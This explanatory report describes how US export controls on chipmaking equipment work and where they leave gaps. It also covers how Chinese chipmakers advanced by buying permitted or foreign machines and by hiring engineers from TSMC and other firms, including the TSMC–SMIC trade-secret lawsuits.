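# How hiring engineers and acquiring foreign equipment let China get around US controls on advanced chipmaking

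## How advanced chips are made and why the United States restricts the means

A semiconductor chip is a small piece of silicon carrying electronic circuits, which are made mostly of microscopic switches called transistors. Phones, cars, weapons and the data centres that run artificial intelligence (AI) all depend on chips, and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. Since 2018 the United States has tried to keep Chinese companies from joining them, chiefly by restricting sales of chipmaking machines. Chinese chipmakers have nevertheless kept advancing. They have hired engineers from Taiwanese and other foreign firms, bought machines that the rules still allow and, in some cases, received machines in breach of the rules.

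### Kinds of chip and the companies that make them

Logic chips, such as the processors in phones, computers and AI data centres, do calculations. Memory chips store data. DRAM holds the data a processor is currently using, and NAND flash keeps data when the power is off. AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers build by stacking DRAM chips.

The industry groups logic chips by node, or manufacturing generation, such as 28 nm, 7 nm or 3 nm. The number, in nanometres (billionths of a metre), once matched the size of a feature on the chip. It no longer does, but a smaller number still means a more advanced process that packs more transistors into the same area. The October 2025 report *Selling the Forges of the Future* counts logic chips at 16/14 nm and below as advanced, roughly in line with American export rules. The report comes from the House Select Committee on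 the CCP, which the US Congress set up to study competition with the Chinese Communist Party. Chips at smaller nodes do the same computing with less power and in less space, which helps in both data centres and missiles. Older chips are cheaper and often more durable, so they are still used almost everywhere, including in weapons.

A fab is a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. Many companies that design chips own no fab and pay a foundry, which makes chips to other firms' designs. TSMC, in Taiwan, is the world's largest foundry. SMIC is China's largest foundry and its most advanced maker of logic chips. Hua Hong, a foundry group in Shanghai, is another leading Chinese chipmaker. Huawei, the telecommunications and phone company, is China's largest chip designer and, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), SMIC's principal customer. CXMT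 is China's leading maker of DRAM, and YMTC is its leading maker of NAND flash.

### From bare wafer to working chip

Chips are made on wafers, thin disks of silicon that measure 300 mm across in modern fabs and yield many chips each. A wafer passes through dozens of different machines, which add and remove material until the wires and transistors are in place, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Five toolmakers have an estimated 80–85% of the world market for these machines: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands, and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

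A new layer starts with deposition, in which a machine coats the wafer with a very thin film of metal, insulator or other material. In the most exacting cases, the machine adds one layer of atoms at a time. Applied Materials leads in deposition, and Lam Research is its main American rival. US firms made 61% of the world's sales of deposition tools in 2024, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

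Lithography then prints the circuit pattern. A coating machine, usually from Tokyo Electron, spreads a light-sensitive chemical (photoresist) over the film. The lithography machine uses light to project a shrunken image of the layer's pattern onto the photoresist from a plate called a mask. A developing liquid washes away part of the photoresist and leaves a stencil. ASML sells about four-fifths of all lithography equipment by value. Its Japanese competitors, Nikon and Canon, are strongest in machines for older nodes.

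Light of a shorter wavelength prints finer lines, and the main kinds of lithography machine are named after the light they use. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use wavelengths of 248 or 193 nm. In immersion DUV machines, the most advanced kind that China can still buy, a film of water between the last lens and the wafer lets the optics focus more sharply. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nm, which is very hard to produce. According to *Protecting the Foundation* (Chris McGuire, 2025), a laser strikes droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second, turning each into a plasma that emits the light, and a series of near-perfect mirrors carries it to the wafer. One EUV machine has more than 100,000 parts, costs hundreds of millions of dollars and fills three Boeing 747s when shipped. ASML is the only commercial maker of EUV machines and has never exported one to China.

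Even with EUV, the older DUV machines still print most layers of every modern chip, as McGuire notes. By printing a layer in several passes, a fab can use them to make much finer features than a single exposure allows. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Export Control Loopholes* points out that this is awkward for regulators, because the same immersion DUV machine can make both 28 nm chips, which the controls don't restrict, and 7 nm chips, which they are meant to prevent.

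The next step is etching, which cuts the printed pattern into the film. The advanced method uses a plasma, a gas of charged particles, to eat away whatever the photoresist leaves bare, and it must stop at the right depth across billions of features. Lam Research specializes in etching machines, and its chief competitors are Tokyo Electron and Applied Materials. To make transistors, the fab must also change how well selected parts of the silicon conduct electricity. It uses an ion implanter, which fires charged atoms into the wafer at high speed and in exact doses. Applied Materials is the largest supplier of implanters and also leads in the polishing machines that flatten the wafer dozens of times during production.

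Throughout production, engineers use inspection and measurement tools, KLA's specialty, to find defects and check dimensions with light, electron beams and X-rays. Without these tools, they would learn of a fault only weeks later, when finished chips failed their tests.

The cycle then repeats for the next layer. According to *DML–LLM Hybrid Architecture for Fault Detection and Diagnosis in Sensor-Rich Industrial Systems*, a 2026 engineering paper, a batch of wafers went through 200–500 steps at nodes of 40 nm and above, and may go through 1,000–2,000 at 16 nm and below. The number of steps affects yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. As a rough illustration, if each step independently ruined one chip in a thousand, 61% of the chips would still work after 500 steps, 37% after 1,000, and 14% after 2,000. To keep 90% of its chips through 1,000 steps, a fab would have to cut the damage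 at each step to about one chip in ten thousand.

### Why machines are not enough

By McGuire's figures, equipment makes up 70–80% of the capital cost of an advanced fab, which can cost tens of billions of dollars in total. Even with the equipment, engineers must find a recipe for each step, meaning a combination of settings such as pressure, power, gas flow and temperature that gives the right result on the wafer. Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues (2023), who work on these processes at Lam Research, describe the search in *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*. Because a single experiment costs more than $1,000, engineers test only about a hundred of what may be many trillions of combinations, which they choose by intuition and experience, and often by trial and error.

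To measure the value of this experience, the Lam team simulated one step, etching a deep, narrow hole in silicon dioxide, and asked engineers to find a good recipe at the lowest cost. A recipe picked at random had a 0.003% chance of success. All six professional engineers had doctorates, but three had more than seven years' experience and three had less than one. The senior engineers spent roughly half as much as the juniors for the same progress, and the best engineer reached the target for $105,000. The test covered only six people and one simulated step, so the ratio is a rough estimate. But the juniors lacked job experience rather than education, and a real process has hundreds of such steps.

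The team also tried three optimisation algorithms, which started with no knowledge of the process. Only 13 of their 300 attempts beat the best engineer on cost. When that engineer did the early exploration and the best algorithm took over at a well-chosen moment, the typical cost fell to $52,000. These were simple statistical methods from 2023, so the results are a poor guide to what current AI could do on this task. They do show that the engineer's expertise mattered for knowing which part of an enormous range of possibilities was worth searching.

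Engineers need the same kind of judgement when yield drops. A fault in the finished chip may come from any of a thousand earlier steps, or from a combination of two. Specialists in process integration trace it by comparing defect images, machine logs, measurements and the history of each recipe. These records can total hundreds of gigabytes for a single batch.

Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people gain it by practice and only partly write it down. Someone could copy the files in which a fab keeps its recipes, but a recipe does not record the many settings that failed or why an engineer distrusted one of them. A process also usually needs some retuning when it moves to another machine, even one of the same model. An engineer who has already brought a 7 nm process into production knows much of what the files leave out.

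Toolmakers supply some of the missing knowledge. After selling a tool, they continue to service it with repairs, spare parts, software updates and on-site engineering. The House Select Committee on the CCP concluded that fabs cannot keep their production lines competitive without this continuing support.

### What the US government says the controls are for

In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, greatly widened the restrictions on China. Its rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), sets out the US government's aims at length.

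The first reason for the controls is China's military modernisation. BIS wrote that China was using advanced computing to make military decisions, planning and logistics faster and more accurate, and to improve autonomous systems for radar, signals intelligence and jamming. It also cited the design and testing of nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, where supercomputers are used in place of physical tests. Finally, it raised a human rights concern about the use of AI to monitor and track Chinese citizens.

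BIS acknowledged that the same machines make chips for health care, transport and communications. It restricted them anyway because of military-civil fusion, the Chinese government's policy of removing the barriers that separate civilian research and industry from the armed forces and their suppliers. Earlier American rules generally restricted US citizens and companies only when they knew that their work was contributing to a forbidden use. A seller often cannot know this when a commercial fab may also serve the military, so BIS decided to require a licence for American help with the most advanced chips even when nobody can determine what the chips are for.

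The House Select Committee on the CCP later offered some evidence that the line is blurred in practice. China's armed forces published close to 3,000 notices of AI-related contract awards in 2023 and 2024, and most of the contracts went to organisations outside the traditional defence industry. The notices indicate who supplies the military with AI, but they do not establish whose chips the suppliers used.

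Computing power for AI is part of the military argument for the controls, because BIS treats AI as the means by which advanced chips become useful to an army. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, also presents it as an aim in its own right. It describes US policy since 2018 as an effort to sustain the American lead in advanced chips, computing and AI, and to slow China's development of competing capabilities, which is a broader goal than keeping chips out of weapons.

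The lead the United States seeks has also grown. In 2021 a federal commission on AI recommended that the government formally adopt regulators' longstanding practice of keeping China's chip industry two generations behind, according to The Financial Express's *US panel recommends export 'choke points' to prevent Chinese dominance in semiconductors*. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, rejected a fixed gap and said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible". The second Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the Commerce Department to close loopholes in the equipment controls by extending them to subsystems, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Calls for New Chip Equipment Controls Creative Enforcement* (2025).

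### Why restrict machines as well as chips

The United States also limits sales of finished AI chips to China. McGuire, who worked on these policies at the White House and the State Department, argues that the limits on chips depend on the limits on chipmaking machines, because a country that can make a chip does not need to import it. On this view, a ban on chips works only until Chinese fabs catch up, and how long that takes depends on the ban on machines.

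Controls on chipmaking machines seem likely to last because the machines are hard to smuggle and slow to copy. An AI chip is small and may pass through many resellers, whereas a lithography machine is the size of a bus and comes from one of a handful of companies, which know their customers and send engineers to maintain the machines. A Chinese rival has to reproduce the work of the toolmaker's specialised suppliers as well as the toolmaker's own. ASML buys its lenses and mirrors from a single German company, Carl Zeiss SMT, and told investors in its 2024 annual report that without Zeiss it would effectively have to stop doing business.

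Machines that reached China before a restriction took effect also weaken the controls, because they can print wafers for years if maintained. Restrictions also push Chinese fabs towards Chinese toolmakers, which gain customers they might otherwise have struggled to win. CSET expects this to help the toolmakers. Supporters of the controls reply that China was already committed to replacing foreign equipment. In 2015, years before the broad restrictions, a Chinese government roadmap set targets of making immersion DUV machines domestically by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030.

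This reasoning doesn't easily apply to people. Engineers can change employers without shipping anything through customs, and they can keep working without supplies from their old firm. The 2022 rule limits what Americans may do for advanced Chinese fabs, but a Taiwanese or South Korean engineer who is neither a US citizen nor a US resident can take a job in Shanghai without breaking it.

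## How the US rules work and what they leave open

The American controls on chipmaking machines are part of the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS uses to control commercial goods with military uses. Most of the rules require the seller to get a licence from BIS rather than forbidding the sale outright. For advanced chipmaking in China, BIS usually starts from a presumption of denial, so a licence requirement works much like a ban.

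The regulations always cover a machine made in the United States, even years after it has left the country. Whether they cover a machine made elsewhere depends on its parts, the technology behind it and the buyer. Suppose a company in Singapore builds an etching machine there and sells it for $10 million. The machine contains American parts worth $2 million and, like any modern machine, has control boards full of chips. The company offers an advanced model and a simpler one.

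### Controls by machine, by use and by company

BIS keeps a Commerce Control List of goods, software and technology, and each entry specifies which destinations require a licence. In October 2022 BIS added an entry for certain advanced chipmaking machines. Because this control applies to the machine itself, a seller needs a licence to send one to anyone in China, even a university or a fab that makes only older chips.

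A second control depends on how the buyer will use the goods, and it covers far more goods but fewer buyers. The current text, BIS's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, requires a licence for any item under the regulations, even a pump or a valve, if the seller knows it will help to develop or make chips at a Chinese site that produces advanced ones. Advanced chips are logic chips at 16/14 nm and below, NAND flash with 128 or more layers, and the denser kinds of DRAM. The control doesn't cover packaging and testing unless that work changes the chip's technology level.

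A seller might prefer not to find out what a fab makes, so BIS also requires a licence for chipmaking machines and materials, and related software and technology, when the seller does not know whether the site produces advanced chips. In 2022 BIS advised sellers to get a written statement of use from the fab and check it against whatever else they could learn. A seller that sells through a distributor should try to find out who the final customer is. The control also applies to listed parts that Chinese toolmakers would build into their own machines.

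The Entity List restricts sales to named organisations. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, can add any organisation that it has "reasonable cause to believe" threatens American security or foreign policy interests. The committee adds names by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. A seller generally needs a licence to send a listed organisation anything covered by the regulations, and the organisation's entry specifies how strictly BIS will review applications. Some entries also carry a numbered footnote, which extends the restrictions to certain goods made outside the United States.

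### When American law covers a foreign-made machine

Under the de minimis test, described in BIS's *De minimis U.S. content*, a foreign-made product bound for China normally stays outside the regulations if controlled American parts and software make up no more than 25% of its value. For a few destinations, such as Iran and North Korea, the limit is 10%. BIS doesn't count parts that a seller could send to the same destination without a licence.

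Suppose $1.5 million of the American parts in the Singaporean machine would need a licence if someone shipped them to China separately. The controlled share is then 15%, and the machine passes the test. If the machine had $3 million of such parts, the share would be 30%, and the machine would face the same controls as an American one. The advanced model would then need a licence for any buyer in China. The simpler model would need one if the buyer was on the Entity List, or if the fab made or might make advanced chips. The maker could escape these controls by buying enough of the parts from suppliers outside the United States, so the test gives foreign toolmakers a reason to avoid American components.

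BIS has set the threshold at zero for some machines. If certain immersion DUV machines are going to a fab that makes advanced logic chips, any controlled American content brings them under the regulations, unless the exporting country has such equipment on its own control list. Japan put immersion machines on its list in July 2023.

Whether the foreign direct product rule applies to a product depends mainly on how the product was made. According to BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, the rule covers foreign goods that are the direct product of specified American technology or software. It also covers goods from a foreign plant if the plant, or a major component of it, is a direct product of such technology or software. BIS's *Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024) defines a major component as any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. The rule has about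 a dozen versions, each limited to certain combinations of goods, destinations and buyers.

The rule can cover chips designed and made outside the United States. Huawei, a Chinese company, designed its own phone processors, and TSMC made them in Taiwan, partly with American machines. A version of the rule from August 2020, which BIS's *Foreign Direct Product Rules* links to Footnote 1 of the Entity List, required an American licence for such chips. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei the following month.

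At first, a part covered by the Entity List version of the rule did not necessarily bring the larger product under the regulations, as BIS explained in answers to exporters' questions. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) changed this for chipmaking machines. A machine now meets the product test if it contains a chip made with tools derived from American technology. Such tools are so common in the world's fabs that BIS presumes any chip qualifies. The Singaporean machine therefore meets the test with one ordinary chip on a control board, even if its American parts are worth almost nothing.

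Whether the sale needs a licence then depends on the model and the buyer. The advanced model needs one for any buyer in China. The simpler model needs one only if the sale involves a company marked with Footnote 5 on the Entity List. BIS gives this mark to companies that it believes support, or could come to support, advanced chipmaking in China. If the buyer has no such mark and the American parts stay under the 25% limit, the Singaporean company can sell the simpler model without a licence.

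A Dutch or Japanese company that built either model at home would generally need no American licence under these two versions of the rule. BIS exempted shipments from a group of countries whose governments belong to international export control agreements and have their own legal power to restrict the machines. The list, in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742*, is mostly European but includes Australia, Canada and Japan. Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan are not on it. Chinese-owned companies can't use the main exemption to ship advanced machines from subsidiaries in the listed countries.

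### Letters to companies and limits on Americans

BIS can use an is-informed letter to tell a particular company that it needs a licence for certain shipments to a certain buyer. The requirement takes effect immediately, whereas a published rule can take months to prepare and gives everyone advance warning. Officials can also give the notice orally if they confirm it in writing within two working days. A company that has received no letter must still follow the ordinary rules.

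In 2022 the Commerce Department sent such letters to the chip designers Nvidia and AMD about AI chips, and to Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA about machines for advanced Chinese fabs, according to the Taiwanese news site NOWnews (*封殺中國晶片！美下令設備商「暫停出貨」 華虹半導體遭卡脖子*). The department later turned those restrictions into general rules. The second Trump administration has also used the letters often but has not always followed them with a rule.

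A letter under the end-use control can cover only goods already subject to the regulations. If the simpler Singaporean machine is not subject to them, a letter to its maker cannot cover it.

The US persons rule is meant to cover goods that the other controls miss. It applies to American citizens and permanent residents, companies organised under American law, and anyone in the United States. According to National Law Review, it also covers the foreign branches of American companies. The version in force in August 2026, eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, requires these people and companies to get a licence before they authorise, deliver or service foreign goods for a Chinese company's advanced fab.

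Suppose the simpler Singaporean machine can go to such a fab without a licence. An American on the fab's staff would still need a licence to approve the delivery or maintain the machine. But an American who worked for the Singaporean company could do both without one. The rule exempts individuals employed by companies based in the United States or in a long list of partner countries and territories, including Singapore, Taiwan, Japan and the Netherlands, as long as no Chinese company holds a majority stake in the employer.

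The wording also ties the restriction to goods. The rule excludes clerical work and anything "not directly related to the provision or servicing of specific items" for advanced chipmaking (eCFR). It clearly covers an American manager who approves machine purchases, but it is less clear whether it covers an American who only advises on process recipes. Many Americans left Chinese chip companies after BIS announced the rule, so its effect was wider than this wording might suggest.

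### The main steps from 2020 to 2026

BIS put SMIC and ten related companies on the Entity List on 18 December 2020. It cited military-civil fusion and evidence of dealings between SMIC and organisations of concern in China's military industry. *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020) required a licence for every item covered by the regulations, but it applied a presumption of denial only to items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm and below, including EUV technology. BIS would review all other applications case by case.

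The word "uniquely" narrowed the rule considerably, because most equipment, including immersion DUV machines, is also used to make older chips. Little apart from EUV equipment is needed only for advanced ones. The listing let BIS refuse almost any sale to SMIC, but the presumption of denial covered only a small part of what an advanced fab uses.

The rules of 7 October 2022 applied to all of China. They introduced three measures on chipmaking (the control on certain advanced machines, the end-use control on advanced fabs and the US persons rule) as well as limits on AI chips and supercomputers. The machine and fab controls took effect that day, the US persons rule on 12 October, and most of the limits on AI chips and supercomputers on 21 October. Some goods already on their way could still be exported without a licence before 7 November. BIS expected the three chipmaking measures to produce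 about 80 more licence applications a year, compared with 1,600 for the new chip controls.

A year later, BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) added more types of machine. It also extended the licence requirement to Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo, which made it harder to route machines through them. BIS released the rule in October 2023, and it took effect on 17 November.

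BIS later found that the Chinese companies it was worried about had kept buying machines from outside the United States, many of which depended on American technology or contained chips made with it. It responded with the two new versions of the foreign direct product rule, which it issued on 2 December 2024 and exporters had to follow from 31 December. On the same day it issued them, BIS added more companies to the Entity List, including some Chinese toolmakers. Exporters had asked BIS to name the fabs that made advanced chips, because they found it hard to identify them from outside. BIS agreed that names would make the controls easier to follow, but warned that exporters would still have to check buyers not on the list. It also restricted high-bandwidth memory and confirmed that a software key needs the same permission as the software or hardware it unlocks.

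#### The rule on affiliates

The Entity List restricts companies by name, so a listed company can try to buy through an unlisted subsidiary. Traditionally, a parent's listing did not cover its legally separate subsidiaries. BIS tried to close this gap in September 2025 with the affiliates rule, which automatically extends the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50% owned by listed companies.

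National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains how the rule calculates ownership. The rule adds listed companies' stakes together, so it covers a company if one listed company owns 30% of it and another owns 20%. It also applies down a chain of companies. If a listed chipmaker owns half of a holding company that owns half of a fab, the rule covers the fab, although the chipmaker's indirect share is only a quarter. But the rule tests ownership rather than control, so a listed company with a 49% stake and the right to appoint most of the board would not trigger it.

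The rule was in force for six weeks, from 29 September to 9 November 2025, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*. BIS (2025) then suspended it for a year as part of a trade truce with China. In return, China suspended its restrictions on rare earth mineral exports, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026).

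In September 2026 the two governments extended the truce to 10 January 2027, and on 9 November BIS extended the suspension to the same date. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) points out that BIS has neither changed nor withdrawn the rule, which will take effect again after that date unless BIS acts again. As of early December 2026, a parent company's listing therefore still does not cover its unlisted subsidiaries. Other controls do apply to them, so a seller still needs a licence to send American equipment to a subsidiary's fab if the seller knows that the fab makes advanced chips.

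#### Foreign-owned fabs in China

Some of the advanced fabs in China belong to foreign companies. Samsung makes NAND flash in Xi'an, SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and NAND flash in Dalian, and TSMC makes logic chips in Nanjing. A strict ban would have hurt these companies, which come from two US partners, South Korea and Taiwan, without directly holding back a Chinese chipmaker. BIS applies a presumption of approval to buyers based in the United States or partner countries and territories, unless a Chinese company owns most of the business.

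For some years these companies also held standing permissions that let them import American equipment without applying for each shipment. In 2025 the US government decided to end the permissions on 31 December and replaced them with annual licences for 2026. It said it intended to let the companies run their existing fabs but not expand capacity or upgrade the technology. Annual licences keep the fabs supplied but let the government change the terms every year.

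#### The Hua Hong letters

In April 2026 the Commerce Department ordered several equipment companies to stop some shipments to two Hua Hong sites. The companies are believed to include Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA, according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, *US Halts Chip Tool Shipments to China's Hua Hong* (2026). One site was Fab 6 in Shanghai, which belongs to Hua Hong's contract chipmaking business, Huali. Huali's website described it as a 28/22 nm fab, but Reuters had reported in March that Huali was preparing a 7 nm process there. The other, known as 8a, did not appear on the website and was thought to still be under construction.

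These cases show why BIS needs letters as well as general rules. The end-use control depends on what a seller knows about a site, and it mainly covers sites that already produce advanced chips. A seller can easily misjudge a fab whose official process is 28 nm but which is also developing a 7 nm process, and the control may not cover an unfinished fab because it does not produce chips yet. Companies that receive a letter no longer have to judge for themselves whether a site is covered. Reuters' sources said suppliers could lose billions of dollars in sales, especially if they were equipping a new fab or one moving to more advanced chips.

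Hua Hong may be able to buy substitutes from other foreign companies or Chinese ones. Chris McGuire called the letters an overdue first step, but said they would have no effect unless they also covered shipments from American toolmakers' overseas subsidiaries. The regulations may not reach all of those shipments. If a subsidiary in Southeast Asia builds a less advanced machine with few controlled American parts, the foreign direct product rule may cover it only when the sale involves a Footnote 5 company. A letter that applies only to goods under the regulations would then not cover the machine, even though an American company owns the factory.

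### What the rules leave open

The US persons rule does not stop a Taiwanese engineer from joining SMIC unless the engineer also has American citizenship or a green card, but American law may still cover what the engineer brings to the company. Mondaq's *US Government Imposes Export Restrictions on SMIC, DJI and 75 Other Entities* explains that SMIC's listing applies to software and technology as well as goods. An engineer of any nationality could therefore break the rules by giving SMIC an American toolmaker's confidential manual or process data. Foreign technology can also fall under the regulations if enough of it comes from controlled American technology. For China the threshold is 25%, as it is for goods. But published information and the results of basic research are generally free to share.

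The regulations treat a conversation as a possible transfer of technology, just like a document, but a conversation inside a Chinese fab leaves little evidence for an American investigator. It is also hard to separate a former employer's controlled technology from an engineer's own skill. An engineer who remembers that a certain range of settings ruins the wafer may be passing on a trade secret or simply using professional experience. Taiwan's laws address such cases more directly.

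The main gap in the controls on machines is that the strictest ones cover only certain types. A Chinese company can still buy many other machines if it is not on the Entity List and the seller has good reason to believe that the company's fab makes only older chips. The same machines can often make advanced chips too, so the restriction depends on the buyer telling the truth and not changing its plans for the fab. Moving an American machine to a different user in China can require a new licence. But a foreign machine that was outside the regulations when it was sold may still be outside them when it moves, unless the new user is a Footnote 5 company.

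BIS can also review an American company's application case by case, instead of presuming it will refuse, if a foreign company can sell a machine that does the same job without an American licence. This spares American toolmakers from losing sales that a rival would make anyway, but it means a gap in another country's rules can weaken the American ones.

The largest remaining gap is the exemption for allied toolmakers. ASML and Tokyo Electron mostly follow their own governments' rules when they ship from home, so a Chinese fab can sometimes buy a machine from the Netherlands or Japan that an American company may not sell it. The United States chose to leave this gap. Almost every modern machine contains a chip, and BIS already presumes that any chip was made with American technology, so it could extend its rules to most Dutch and Japanese machines by removing those countries from the exempt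 list. It has so far preferred to persuade the allies to adopt the American restrictions, although the MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would put more pressure on them.

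## What a foundry gains by hiring experienced engineers

An engineer hired from a more advanced company has already made many of the mistakes the fab is about to make. How much this experience helps depends on what the engineer may lawfully use and on the new employer's money and equipment.

### Settings, dead ends and defects

A batch of wafers takes roughly three months to pass through an advanced fab. Engineers can test single steps faster, but they find out whether a whole process works only about four times a year. If a new hire knows from an earlier job that a certain order of steps damages the transistors, and this spares the team four failed batches in a row, the foundry gains a year. The senior engineers in Lam Research's etching simulation had the same advantage over the juniors on a smaller scale.

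Experienced engineers can also find the cause of a fault faster. If chips near the edge of the wafer start to fail, an engineer who has seen the pattern before might first check the ring that surrounds the wafer in the etching machine, because the ring wears away and distorts the plasma at the edge. A team that has never seen the pattern may spend weeks ruling out other causes before finding this one, while the fab keeps making bad wafers.

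The early history of the memory maker CXMT suggests that documents carry only part of this knowledge. According to Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, CXMT licensed patents originally from Qimonda, a German DRAM maker that went bankrupt in 2009, and its leaders said they had also obtained about 2.8 terabytes of Qimonda's technical documents. CXMT then hired Karl-Heinz Kuesters, who had spent 24 years at Qimonda and its predecessors, as a consultant. Wang and colleagues argue that Kuesters could tell CXMT which of Qimonda's design choices to keep and how to take a working memory cell from the laboratory to volume production.

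### Lawful hiring, non-compete agreements and trade secrets

Hiring a rival's engineer is generally lawful, and engineers may use their general skills in a new job. A non-compete agreement limits this, because the engineer promises not to work for a competitor for a fixed period after leaving. The old employer can sue over a breach even if the engineer has revealed no secrets.

Trade secret law protects information, such as a recipe, that a company keeps confidential and that is valuable because rivals lack it. The duty to protect a secret can outlast a non-compete agreement, so an engineer who waits out the full period can still commit theft by bringing a notebook of secrets to the new job. Employers often suspect a former employee of both breaching a non-compete agreement and stealing secrets. When TSMC sued Lo Wei-jen, a former senior vice president who had moved to Intel, it relied on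 a non-compete agreement and also said that Lo had very probably leaked secrets, according to Bloomberg Law's *TSMC Sues Ex-Executive Over Move to Join Intel* (2025).

South Korea makes it a crime to send designated "national core technology" abroad. In February 2026 its Supreme Court held that acquiring, using and disclosing a trade secret are separate offences, according to the Miami Herald's *Ex-Samsung manager gets 6 years, 4 months in chip leak case*. An engineer who never copied a document can therefore be guilty of knowingly using one that a colleague copied. Taiwan also restricts recruitment by Chinese companies, so a recruiter there can break the law even when the engineer does not.

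### TSMC's lawsuits against SMIC

SMIC was founded in 2000 and recruited heavily from TSMC. TSMC's executives had become suspicious by early 2002, as many of its staff left for SMIC, according to the Los Angeles Times (2005). In December 2003, TSMC sued SMIC in California for patent infringement and theft of trade secrets, alleging that SMIC had hired more than 100 TSMC employees (TSMC, 2003).

In a later filing, TSMC said that SMIC expected recruits to bring "presents" of the latest TSMC technology. One witness estimated that SMIC had copied 90% of its 0.18-micron (180 nm) logic process. A TSMC manager alleged that SMIC offered employees 50,000 shares and 50,000 options each, and senior staff 80,000 of both, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chip rivals step up their court battle*. SMIC called the filings a "courtroom smear campaign".

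TSMC and SMIC settled in 2005. SMIC agreed to pay $175 million over six years, and each company licensed the other's patents until the end of 2010. TSMC promised not to sue over the acts it had listed, but it did not license its trade secrets to SMIC, according to Design & Reuse's *SMIC Reaches Settlement with TSMC*.

In August 2006 TSMC sued SMIC again, alleging that it had broken their settlement and used TSMC secrets in its processes at 0.13 micron and below. TSMC claimed that SMIC had copied documents down to their typographical errors, according to LexisNexis' *TSMC v. SMIC*. In November 2009 a jury found largely for TSMC, and the companies settled before the jury set damages. TSMC (2009) announced that SMIC would pay $200 million on top of the $135 million it had already paid. SMIC also gave TSMC about 8% of its shares, according to MCADCafe's *SMIC Settles All Pending Lawsuits with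 TSMC*.

TSMC won $335 million in cash and a stake in SMIC, but SMIC stayed in business and kept its engineers. The copied processes still did not let SMIC catch up with TSMC, which began volume production at 28 nm in 2011, four years before SMIC. Each new node needs new materials and recipes, so a stolen process loses much of its value within a few years unless the company can develop the next one itself.

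### Liang Mong-song at TSMC, Samsung and SMIC

Liang Mong-song is the engineer most closely linked to SMIC's later progress. Born in Taiwan, he earned a doctorate at Berkeley, joined TSMC in 1992 and became a senior director of research and development there. He left in February 2009, some years after TSMC passed him over for promotion, and later taught at Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea, whose main backer is Samsung. His non-compete agreement expired in February 2011. That July he became a chief technology officer at Samsung, according to TIPLO's *TSCM Wins Case Against Former Exec for Leaking Trade Secrets to Samsung* (2015).

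Samsung was then having trouble moving from 28 nm to 20 nm. Liang argued that it should skip 20 nm and go straight to 14 nm with FinFETs, transistors whose raised, fin-shaped channel leaks less current. Samsung began mass production at 14 nm in 2015, about half a year ahead of TSMC's competing process, and won part of Apple's order for the iPhone 6s processor. TSMC argued that Liang could have saved Samsung much time and money by advising it which direction to take, even without revealing any secrets.

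TSMC had sued Liang in Taiwan in 2011. It asked the court to stop Liang from disclosing its secrets, from telling Samsung about its research staff, and from working for Samsung until the end of 2015. The trial court granted the first two requests but refused the third because the non-compete agreement had expired. An appeal court granted the third too, citing Samsung's ties to the university. The Supreme Court upheld that ruling in August 2015, when the ban had only about four months left and Samsung was already making 14 nm chips. TIPLO describes the ruling as the first Taiwanese judgment to bar a former executive from working for a competitor after a non-compete agreement had expired.

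The judgment came in a civil case about what Liang could do from then on, and it did not establish how much of Samsung's process came from TSMC. Press reports nevertheless often treat it as proof that Liang gave TSMC's technology to Samsung. VietTimes' *Lương Mạnh Tùng* warns against crediting Samsung's advance to one person, since the advance also required the company's own research, investment and production staff.

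SMIC announced Liang's appointment as co-chief executive on 16 October 2017 (Patterson, 2017, *Leaker of TSMC Secrets Joins SMIC as Co-CEO*). At the time, SMIC's most advanced process in production was 28 nm. It started volume production at 14 nm in late 2019 and was shipping a 7 nm chip by 2021. In 2023, a 7 nm processor it made for Huawei appeared in a phone.

Liang described this period in a resignation letter that circulated online in December 2020, after SMIC appointed his former boss at TSMC, Chiang Shang-yi, as vice-chairman. Liang complained that nobody had consulted him. He wrote that he had led more than 2,000 engineers through five generations of technology, from 28 nm to 7 nm, in about three years, and that most companies would have needed more than ten. He was defending his record, so he had every reason to present it favourably. Liang later withdrew the resignation, and Chiang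 left in November 2021, according to Verdict. Liang rarely appears in public now but was still co-chief executive in October 2026, according to SETN's *梁孟松低調神隱4年*.

### HSMC and Quanxin

Before joining SMIC's management, Chiang ran HSMC, a foundry project in Wuhan. Promoters and the local government launched it in 2017 with a planned investment of 128 billion yuan. Quanxin, a similar project in Jinan, followed in 2019. Both planned to make logic chips at 14 nm and below. Nikkei Asia reported in August 2020 that each had hired more than 50 former TSMC engineers and managers, and that HSMC had offered as much as two and a half times their total pay at TSMC.

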